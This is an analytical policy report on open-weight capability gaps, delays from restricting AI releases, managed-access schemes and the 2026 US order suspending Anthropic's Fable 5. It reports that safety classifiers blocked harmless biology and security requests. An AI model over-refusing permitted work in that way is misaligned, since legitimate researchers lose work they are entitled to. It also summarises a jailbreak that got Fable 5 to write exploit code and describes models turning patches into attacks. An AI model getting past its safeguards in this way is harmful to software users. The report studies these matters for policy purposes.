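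## How long a restriction delays a capability, and who gains from the delay

A government that keeps one company's model off the market usually only delays the capability, because other companies keep training their own models. The restriction is effective until someone publishes an equally capable model. What it achieves depends on how many months that takes and on who makes better use of them.

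### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. AISI matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it.

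AISI trusts the network result less because it used few such networks and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025. The narrower gap has since "broadly held", according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

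In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index that combines the results of different hacking tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

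The three-month figure for December comes from Raschka, who measured general ability. He took each major open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

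These figures differ partly because they use different end dates for the delay. AISI counted to the release of the open-weight model, while Epoch AI counted to the day of its analysis. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, so counting to that date would cut Epoch AI's figure to between four and six months, which agrees well with AISI's.

How far open-weight models lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at about four months in general ability since January 2026, but about seven months in working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. Even within security work, testers disagreed about GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, while Aspen Digital cites tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which it compared well with such models at half the cost.

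Tests with publicly available questions may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on these tests and eight to ten months on private ones. This is probably because developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. If so, the true gap is longer than most published estimates.

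The gap's trend is harder to determine. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on how long a task models can complete to estimate the gap at 4.4 months. In that data, the length doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But Raschka's figures show no steady decline. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

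### From a gap to a delay

These measurements are only a rough guide, because how long a restriction delays a capability depends on which company it stops. Anthropic's restricted launch of Mythos Preview in April gave defenders nearly five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. If China had then forbidden Z.ai to publish those weights, attackers would have waited about ten weeks for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Stopping the leading developer causes a longer delay than stopping a follower, because followers reach the same capability at about the same time as each other.

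Temporarily restricting Mythos gave the defenders in Project Glasswing time to find flaws before anyone could download a comparable model. Uren (2026) concluded in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open-weight models had made the argument about who should have Mythos irrelevant. That is right about any permanent restriction, but it undervalues the time defenders gain from a temporary one.

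The delay can also be longer than the gap if the restriction starts before a model is released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores with private models before they released anything. If a developer told the government about a dangerous ability during training, the government would have those extra weeks.

### How an ability spreads without a leak

Z.ai did not need stolen weights from Anthropic to produce a model that could attack Firefox. Capabilities spread in at least four ordinary ways, and restricting weights does not completely stop any of them.

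Companies working on the same problem often solve it at about the same time. AISI found that two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. If Anthropic had never trained Mythos Preview, a model with much the same skill would still have appeared within weeks. Z.ai later reached a similar level by training GLM-5.3 on security tasks, a method any well-equipped developer could think of.

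Published methods shorten the work further, because a company that reads how another company trained a model can skip the experiments that failed. Google researchers, for example, described the transformer in a 2017 paper that any rival could read. Even a company that keeps its methods secret helps rivals when it announces a result, because they then know that the goal is reachable and worth paying for.

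Capabilities also get cheaper to train and run over time, so more people can afford to use them when they arrive in open form. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the computing needed to match a model falls by two thirds a year. At that rate, a five-month delay cuts the cost of matching a model by more than a third. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. In AISI's tests, one long attack on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the older Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

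The fourth way is distillation, which some American companies regard as theft. Amodei argues in his statement for Anthropic that distillation cannot give China models equal to the best American ones but can bring its models "within a few months" of them. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, so restricting who may use a closed model slows it down. This is one of the few ways a restriction lengthens the gap. Such a restriction doesn't help against a rival whose model learns by practice, as Z.ai's did.

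### A rule in one country when others publish

Raschka's scores can be used to estimate how a ban on publishing weights would affect general ability. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind them.

If the United States had banned American companies from publishing weights, the best downloadable model would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the ban would not have delayed the most advanced open-weight capabilities. If China alone had imposed such a ban early enough to stop Kimi K3.1 Pro and its Chinese competitors, the best downloadable model would have been Ergo, and those capabilities would have been delayed by 84 days. Only a ban in both countries would have caused a much longer delay.

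American rules can still delay a capability while only American companies have it, just as Anthropic delayed one with Mythos Preview. Once a Chinese developer has caught up and wants to publish, the Chinese government decides whether to allow it.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the Chinese government wants both development and security and has not decided how to balance them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source, which many observers took as a decision in favour of openness. Webster thinks they overlooked the rest of the speech. Xi next called for more awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable, and he ended by warning about loss of control. Chinese law also requires officials to give development and security equal weight.

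The Chinese government could have stopped companies from releasing the weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster infers that officials did not consider these models an unacceptable risk. In November, three months after his article appeared, Moonshot published the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can build working attacks on widely used software. The same inference now extends to that model.

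China gains a good deal from these releases, which spread Chinese technology, win customers for related services, help start-ups attract investors, and relieve a shortage of chips. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other firms serve the users Moonshot could not. American limits on chip exports, which Amodei supports as a way to slow Chinese AI, may therefore give Chinese companies another reason to publish their models' weights.

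Webster doubts that fear of dissent will make the Chinese Communist Party restrict open models, though foreign governments might hope it will. People in China pass through several layers of identity checks to get online, the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and officials are probably right to think they have the domestic internet under control. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem to him a more plausible reason for restrictions, though evidently they have not yet been enough.

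If Webster is right, American officials have something to negotiate about. A flaw in common software endangers Chinese banks as well as American ones. Hedlin argues that an agreement would be easier if American companies also published leading open-weight models, because both governments would then be limiting their own companies' models. An American proposal to restrict a kind of product that only China makes would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor. The drawback of this strategy is that the United States would have to add to the supply of capable open-weight models to gain a say in controlling them.

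### What a delay is worth

Whether a few months are worth having depends on what happens during them. Suppose that a restriction delays an ability by L months. Its net gain is then

L × (coverage × monthly harm − overblocking × monthly benefit) + D

The monthly harm and benefit are what the ability would cause in an average month of the delay if nobody restricted it. D is the harm prevented after the restriction ends by defences that people built during the delay.

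Two invented cases each involve a delay of five months. In the first, a model can exploit a set of software flaws. Without a restriction, criminals would cause $500 million of damage, an average of $100 million a month over the five months, though nearly all of it would occur in the six weeks before repairs reach users. They would also leave back doors, which are hidden ways into a system that survive the repair, and later use them to cause another $500 million of damage. The restriction stops 60% of this damage.

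In the second case, a model can help someone start an epidemic. Each month there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone does, and the epidemic would cost $1 trillion, so the expected cost is also $100 million a month. A vaccine takes three years with or without the restriction. In both cases the model would bring honest users $200 million a month, and the restriction blocks 20% of that.

| Invented figures | Software flaws | Epidemic |
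|---|---|---|
| Time needed for the defence | 6 weeks | 36 months |
| Harm prevented during the delay | $300 million | $300 million |
| Benefit lost during the delay | $200 million | $200 million |
| Lasting gain (D) | $300 million | $0 |
| Net gain | $400 million | $100 million |
| Net gain if coverage is only 30% | $100 million | −$50 million |

The software restriction does better because the repairs are finished by the time it ends. Attackers who then get the model find the flaws fixed, and they have had less chance to plant back doors. The restriction's benefits would still exceed its costs even if half of the blocked attackers found another model. But it lasts longer than necessary. A two-month restriction would prevent the same harm and cost honest users only $80 million, for a net gain of $520 million.

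In the epidemic case, a five-month delay leaves the world no better protected, because the vaccine arrives 31 months after the delay ends. If a patient attacker waits, the restriction only postpones the attack. A three-year delay would help far more, but no single government can expect to achieve one while open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months.

The lasting gain can be negative. If the restriction also blocks people working on the vaccine and delays it by two months, that adds $200 million of expected harm and turns the $100 million gain into a $100 million loss. The value of a restriction on biology therefore depends heavily on whether it lets these researchers through.

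This calculation doesn't show that governments should worry less about biology. If the monthly chance of an epidemic is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the same five-month delay is worth $2.8 billion. Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth. The calculation does suggest that software needs short delays timed to the repairs, while biology needs either a lasting agreement between countries or measures that still work after a rival publishes, such as stockpiles, better ventilation and filtering of training data.

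A vaccine may take less than three years. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. But most of the world waited much longer for doses, and even 11 months is longer than any of the recent estimates of the gap.

### Does openness favour defenders?

The calculation assumes that attackers and defenders both gain from a model and estimates only how much each gains. Supporters of openness often claim that defenders gain more. They borrow this claim from computer security, where many experts favour disclosing flaws because disclosure leads to repairs.

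In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned that AI researchers could not assume the same of their own work. They argued that the effect of publishing depends on factors that vary by field: whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, how much effort defenders will put into finding a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

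Software flaws can usually be fixed quickly, but a weakness in the human body, or in people's willingness to trust a familiar voice on the phone, can take much longer to address. Publishing knowledge about that kind of weakness may therefore help attackers for years before it helps anyone else.

The paper offers a framework but no measurements. It also deals mostly with research that people have to read and understand themselves, but a capable model can do much of that work for an attacker, and can also find and write the fix for a defender.

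**Software.** Events in 2026 support both sides. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, when it had early access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. But a fix doesn't protect users until they receive it. In Epoch AI's experiment on Firefox, Ament and colleagues gave GLM 5.3 up to 48 hours to build an attack from a published fix, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which still leaves attackers days to use such an attack before the fix reaches users.

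Keeping source code secret no longer prevents a patch from being turned into an attack. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model turned eight of them into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites a researcher at the security firm Dream who said that an attacker had built a working attack nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and aimed it at government customers. Experts quoted in the article expect AI to help defenders more in the long run, but only after two or three years in which attackers automate first.

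Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, tested these expectations in October. Security researchers had found the flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation.

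Defenders seem to have won that race, though people who wanted to read the news or look something up were left somewhat worse off. The case fits Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis fairly well. A good repair existed and many people worked hard on it, but the hard part was installing it on millions of separately run websites.

The case is weaker evidence about open weights. The researchers used models from two companies that keep their best systems closed, so it mainly shows what AI can do for defenders, whoever holds the weights. Five days is also too short to rule out quiet intrusions, which victims often discover months later.

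*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) draws a bolder conclusion from the same autumn. Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. After the PHP flaws and a series of other disclosures, he largely stood by this argument but admitted he was nervous, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly change in how the industry works.

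Lambert's prediction about GLM-5.3 has held up better than the warnings of disaster he quotes, but it is weaker evidence about what an open release in April would have done. In April, software still had all the flaws that defenders repaired before GLM-5.3 came out. The calm after August may be partly a result of the restriction Lambert considers unnecessary, though there is no way to test this.

In biology, the first question is whether AI models help attackers much at all. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet and leading AI models, and the other half could use only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code.

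Access to the models made no significant difference. Of the people who had access, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who did not. This is better evidence than any written test because it measures what people did with their hands. People had expected a larger effect because many models answer laboratory questions very well.

But only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. A trial with so few successes would miss a doubling of the success rate more often than not. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but those differences could be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to more than double.

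The trial also tested novices, and a trained biologist might get more out of a model, or need it less. More importantly, it tested models from mid-2025. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models of 2026 on biology and hacking, and refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. So anyone can now download a model that is probably better at biology than those the novices used. The trial is a good reason to doubt that the open-weight models of 2025 would enable an amateur to start an epidemic, but regulators would need a larger trial with current models before drawing the same conclusion about those of 2026.

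## What controlled access costs legitimate users

Under managed access, a company gives the public a restricted version of its model and vetted users a less restricted one. Supporters of restrictions usually propose this when scientists fear losing useful knowledge, since a virologist or a security team can apply for what the public can't have. How well it addresses that concern depends on how often the controls block legitimate users, how long vetting takes and who fails to qualify.

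### One model, two services

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Fable 5, classifiers check whether each request is about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If they detect one that is, an older, weaker model (at first Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The classifiers also check the files and search results the model reads, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user's question is harmless.

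Anthropic also keeps all traffic on both models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It then deletes nearly all of these records, and it logs each time a person views them. But a bank or hospital whose agreement with Anthropic ruled out any storage had to give up that protection to use the new models. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a system that would store the records in the customer's own cloud account. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the model without retention.

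### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government intervened. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not give details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

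The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The selected American organisations regained access to that model, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

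### Why lawyers called it new

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

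The department regularly sends such letters in private to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but those letters concern particular customers. This one covered everyone who was not American. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using that worry to restrict people in every country.

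The department also treated the model itself as controlled technology for the first time. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not specify that item.

The most far-reaching step was to count using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department authority over such use, which suggests that the department did not already have it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Under the department's interpretation,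 many ordinary cloud services could need licences too.

### Who lost access, and for what

The foreigners who lost access included people the United States had reason to help. Ten days before the order, the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access to Mythos Preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos and lost it within days.

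Chatham House adds that restricting foreign access shuts out foreign safety institutes, which weakens the evidence about what these models can do. For example, an order meant to protect Fable 5's safeguards barred Britain's AISI, the foreign testers who had come closest to breaking them. Before the launch, outside testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief trial.

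Anthropic disputes that the Amazon report justified the order. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models found the same flaws and that all eight models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. One of the eight was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which an American order to Anthropic could not affect. If this is right, the order did almost nothing to restrict the ability that prompted it, while it blocked all legitimate use of both models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish its own evidence. Officials may have feared that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one.

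To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Since the models returned, the classifier has also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

A company that had already checked its users' nationality could have obeyed the order without cutting off Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. Such checks would make a future order less disruptive, but they would also make it easier to exclude people by nationality and would require every user to hand over more personal information.

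### What the classifiers blocked

Fable 5's classifiers were stopping harmless requests before the government was involved. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the launch. The same question soon received a normal answer. Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked because it judged that the alternative was delaying the whole release by weeks or months.

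Security workers had similar trouble. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic later published the four categories its classifiers use for security requests, which range from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as incident response and log analysis. Lee's rerouted requests therefore seem to have been mistakes by Anthropic's own standard.

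Other blocks are intentional. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, need help with exploits just as criminals do. A classifier usually cannot verify who is making a request or whether the system's owner has agreed to the test. Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

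In biology, too, legitimate and harmful requests can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of a snake's venom. A request to study how a venom makes blood pressure collapse could come from a drug company or from someone planning to poison people.

### Have the false alarms fallen?

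At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. This figure differs from the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifiers blocked, because it includes requests that Anthropic meant to block. It also averages over people who never ask about biology or security, such as a novelist who might never see a fallback. A biologist in June would have seen fallbacks for almost every request.

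In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, and Fable 5 then rerouted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Patients could ask about symptoms and lab results, and doctors got more help with clinical work. But questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

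Fable 5.1 followed in September, with about 60% fewer security interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let the model look for software flaws, though not build exploits for them. Anthropic still expected Fable 5.1's safeguards to trigger more often than those of the less capable Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still warns users of Fable 5.2, released in November, to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity. It also says that customers pay for some requests that the biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything. Anthropic does not charge for such blocks in cybersecurity. It explains the difference by saying that false positives are rarer in biology, but does not give the false-positive rate for either field.

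The best public measure of how much users lose because of the safeguards comes from tests run on both Fable and Mythos, which differ only in their safeguards. On coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The average user therefore loses little. But these tests were not made up of the work that the classifiers target, so they provide almost no information about how much a virologist loses.

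Sending a request to a weaker model is much better for the user than refusing it, but the user loses capability. Biology requests to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 5, which completed 29.0% of the scientific tasks on its own, compared with 52.6% for Fable 5.1. A researcher with a difficult problem may therefore get an assistant that needs constant checking instead of a useful one.

### Why most flagged requests can be innocent

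Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a month, and 20 come from people trying to make a weapon. A very accurate classifier catches 19 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless questions, or about 10,000. About 99.8% of the flagged questions are therefore harmless.

Now suppose the company cuts the false alarms by 85%, to 1,500. Honest users would notice the improvement, but almost 99% of the flagged questions would still be harmless. To bring that share down to half, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless question in 50,000.

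A flag is therefore very weak evidence against the person who sent the request. It can justify sending the question to a weaker model, which barely inconveniences an honest user, but not closing the account or reporting the user to the police. To do either, a company would first need other evidence, such as a pattern across many requests. The best argument for keeping logs is that they can provide this evidence.

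The false alarms are also concentrated among a few people. If the 10,000 harmless questions that are blocked come mainly from several hundred virologists, the average false-alarm rate is still 1%, but the model hardly works for them. Because this group is small, a company can vet its members, loosen the classifier for them and leave it strict for everyone else.

### Getting vetted as a security worker

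Anthropic's first programme for security workers offered a single level of access to its mid-range models. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked one morning and approved for it that afternoon. OpenAI has a similar programme, and on 30 April it limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders.

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers, which include Mythos models. The main conditions in its *Cyber Verification Program* are as follows.

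| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days | None by default |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None | 25 |

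An individual has to show government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that an outside company, Persona, carries out Anthropic's identity checks. Organisations also give their registration number and describe their security work. For the Red Team tier, they must run background checks on staff, control the devices staff use and provide evidence of their expertise, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw.

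These rules fix one weakness of Project Glasswing, which began with about 50 organisations that Anthropic chose. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program can now apply for the Defense tier and expect an answer in two days.

The rules are harder on people who do offensive security work alone. A freelance penetration tester, however experienced, can get help checking a flaw but not building an exploit. A small firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent client work. These requirements keep out criminals who register a company just to get access, but they also exclude skilled testers who recently left a large firm to start their own. Nobody on a free account can apply. From 15 December, even the Defense tier will require stronger login security, which is easy for a bank but may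 be a nuisance for a volunteer project.

Anthropic reviews each application for the Specialized tier with the US government, so a team that protects a European power grid might need American approval to get help. The published rules do not list a nationality requirement, but after June a foreign operator would be unwise to depend on access that the US government can end within hours.

The classifiers still block some approved users by mistake. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said that the company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and gave them an appeal form. Under the October rules, rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Neither version sends disputes to anyone outside the company.

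An outside reviewer would be a modest improvement. It could examine a sample of refusals, publish the share that were wrong and order a quick second look when a security team is responding to an attack and can't wait a week. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July, when closed models refused to analyse its attack logs.

### A longer wait for biologists

Biologists had to wait longer before they could apply. At the June launch, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers to a special programme within weeks. In August, it was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models. Around then, it announced the first participants in the new Life Sciences Verification Program, and in September it planned to open enrolment to more scientists soon. That month, only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic was discussing wider access with the government.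 Scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the verification programme.

The delay probably slowed some legitimate research. Anthropic reported in June that its protein designers had sped up parts of their work about tenfold with Mythos 5. Academic biologists with similar projects had to use a weaker model for at least two months, and most waited longer. There is no public estimate of how much research they lost, and some may have used another company's model instead. A disease laboratory in Brazil or Kenya had even less chance of early access than one in Boston.

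Managed access therefore works much better when the programme for vetted users opens on the day the restrictions take effect. A regulator could require this. It would sometimes delay the public release, but the people with the strongest case for using a dangerous ability would no longer get it last.

### Publishing a result without its dangerous data

Managed access can also protect scientific publication. The best recent example is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, which Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published in Science in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software that compares each order with known dangerous sequences. The Microsoft-led team asked whether AI could disguise a dangerous protein by rewriting its sequence while keeping its shape and, probably, its function.

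The researchers used freely available design tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, including toxins and parts of viruses. They worked only on computers and never made the proteins. They then ran the DNA sequences through four screening programs, which recognised the natural versions well but missed many of the variants. Before publishing, the team told the US government and the screening companies so that the companies could fix their software. After the fixes, the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

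The journal published the findings and the general method, while the team gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Full publication would have given anyone a list of sequences for testing ways around the screening, but many screening companies and scientists would not have known about the problem if nothing had been published. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is and checks who applicants are and what they want the data for. Those it approves sign an agreement limiting how they may use the data.

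Officials had looked for an arrangement like this for the bird flu papers in 2012 but failed to find one in time. This time the team set it up before publication. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the data available over the long term, and the team arranged to release the material if it stops being dangerous.

The arrangement suited this paper unusually well because most readers needed to know that the gap existed and how well the repairs worked, and only a few needed the sequences. Far more people needed the list of bird flu mutations than needed these sequences. IBBIS also has no competing product to sell, unlike a company that decides who may use its best model.

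Under controlled access, a scientist who wants to repeat the experiment exactly must apply for the files, and an approved user could still leak them. A skilled person could also generate similar variants with the same public design tools, so the restriction mostly keeps less skilled people from getting such variants ready-made. Keeping the method secret would have protected more, but restricting the files instead let the screening companies and the public learn about the flaw.

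## Whether access rules favour some firms

A company that decides who may use its best model can keep that model from its competitors. A safety rule can similarly disadvantage competitors across a whole industry. Critics have accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it ought to restrain. A company's motives for supporting a rule are hard to prove, but critics can examine how the rule affects its rivals. Even a rule that prevents harm may hurt those rivals more than necessary.

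Rules can shift competition through compliance costs that small firms struggle to pay, bans on how a rival releases its models, early access for chosen partners, and terms that forbid customers from building competing models. All four caused disputes in 2026.

### The accusation and Amodei's reply

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks compared a possible AI regulator to the DMV, the US state offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval, and said China would not accept the same constraints.

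Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* on the blog Techdirt, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good" instead. He also attacks the Trump administration's talk of restricting Chinese models, so he is not an ally of Sacks.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He pointed out that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but said this is because computing is expensive, and that open-weight models need it too.

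Kahn sides with Amodei on regulation, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though large chains probably find it easier to comply with the rules. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. AI therefore has fewer competitors to begin with, and losing one matters more.

Anthropic's positions do not all favour Anthropic. Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, although he acknowledges in his statement for Anthropic that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition". But he also supports mandatory tests that would be harder for open models to pass.

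### Compliance costs

A Massachusetts bill shows how testing can become a fixed cost. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and civil penalties. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. Large companies evidently do not always prefer the stricter rule, even when they could afford it more easily than their rivals.

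If each round of tests costs $2 million, two rounds a year would cost $4 million. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August, so the tests would cost it about 0.006% of revenue. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 20% of it on the tests.
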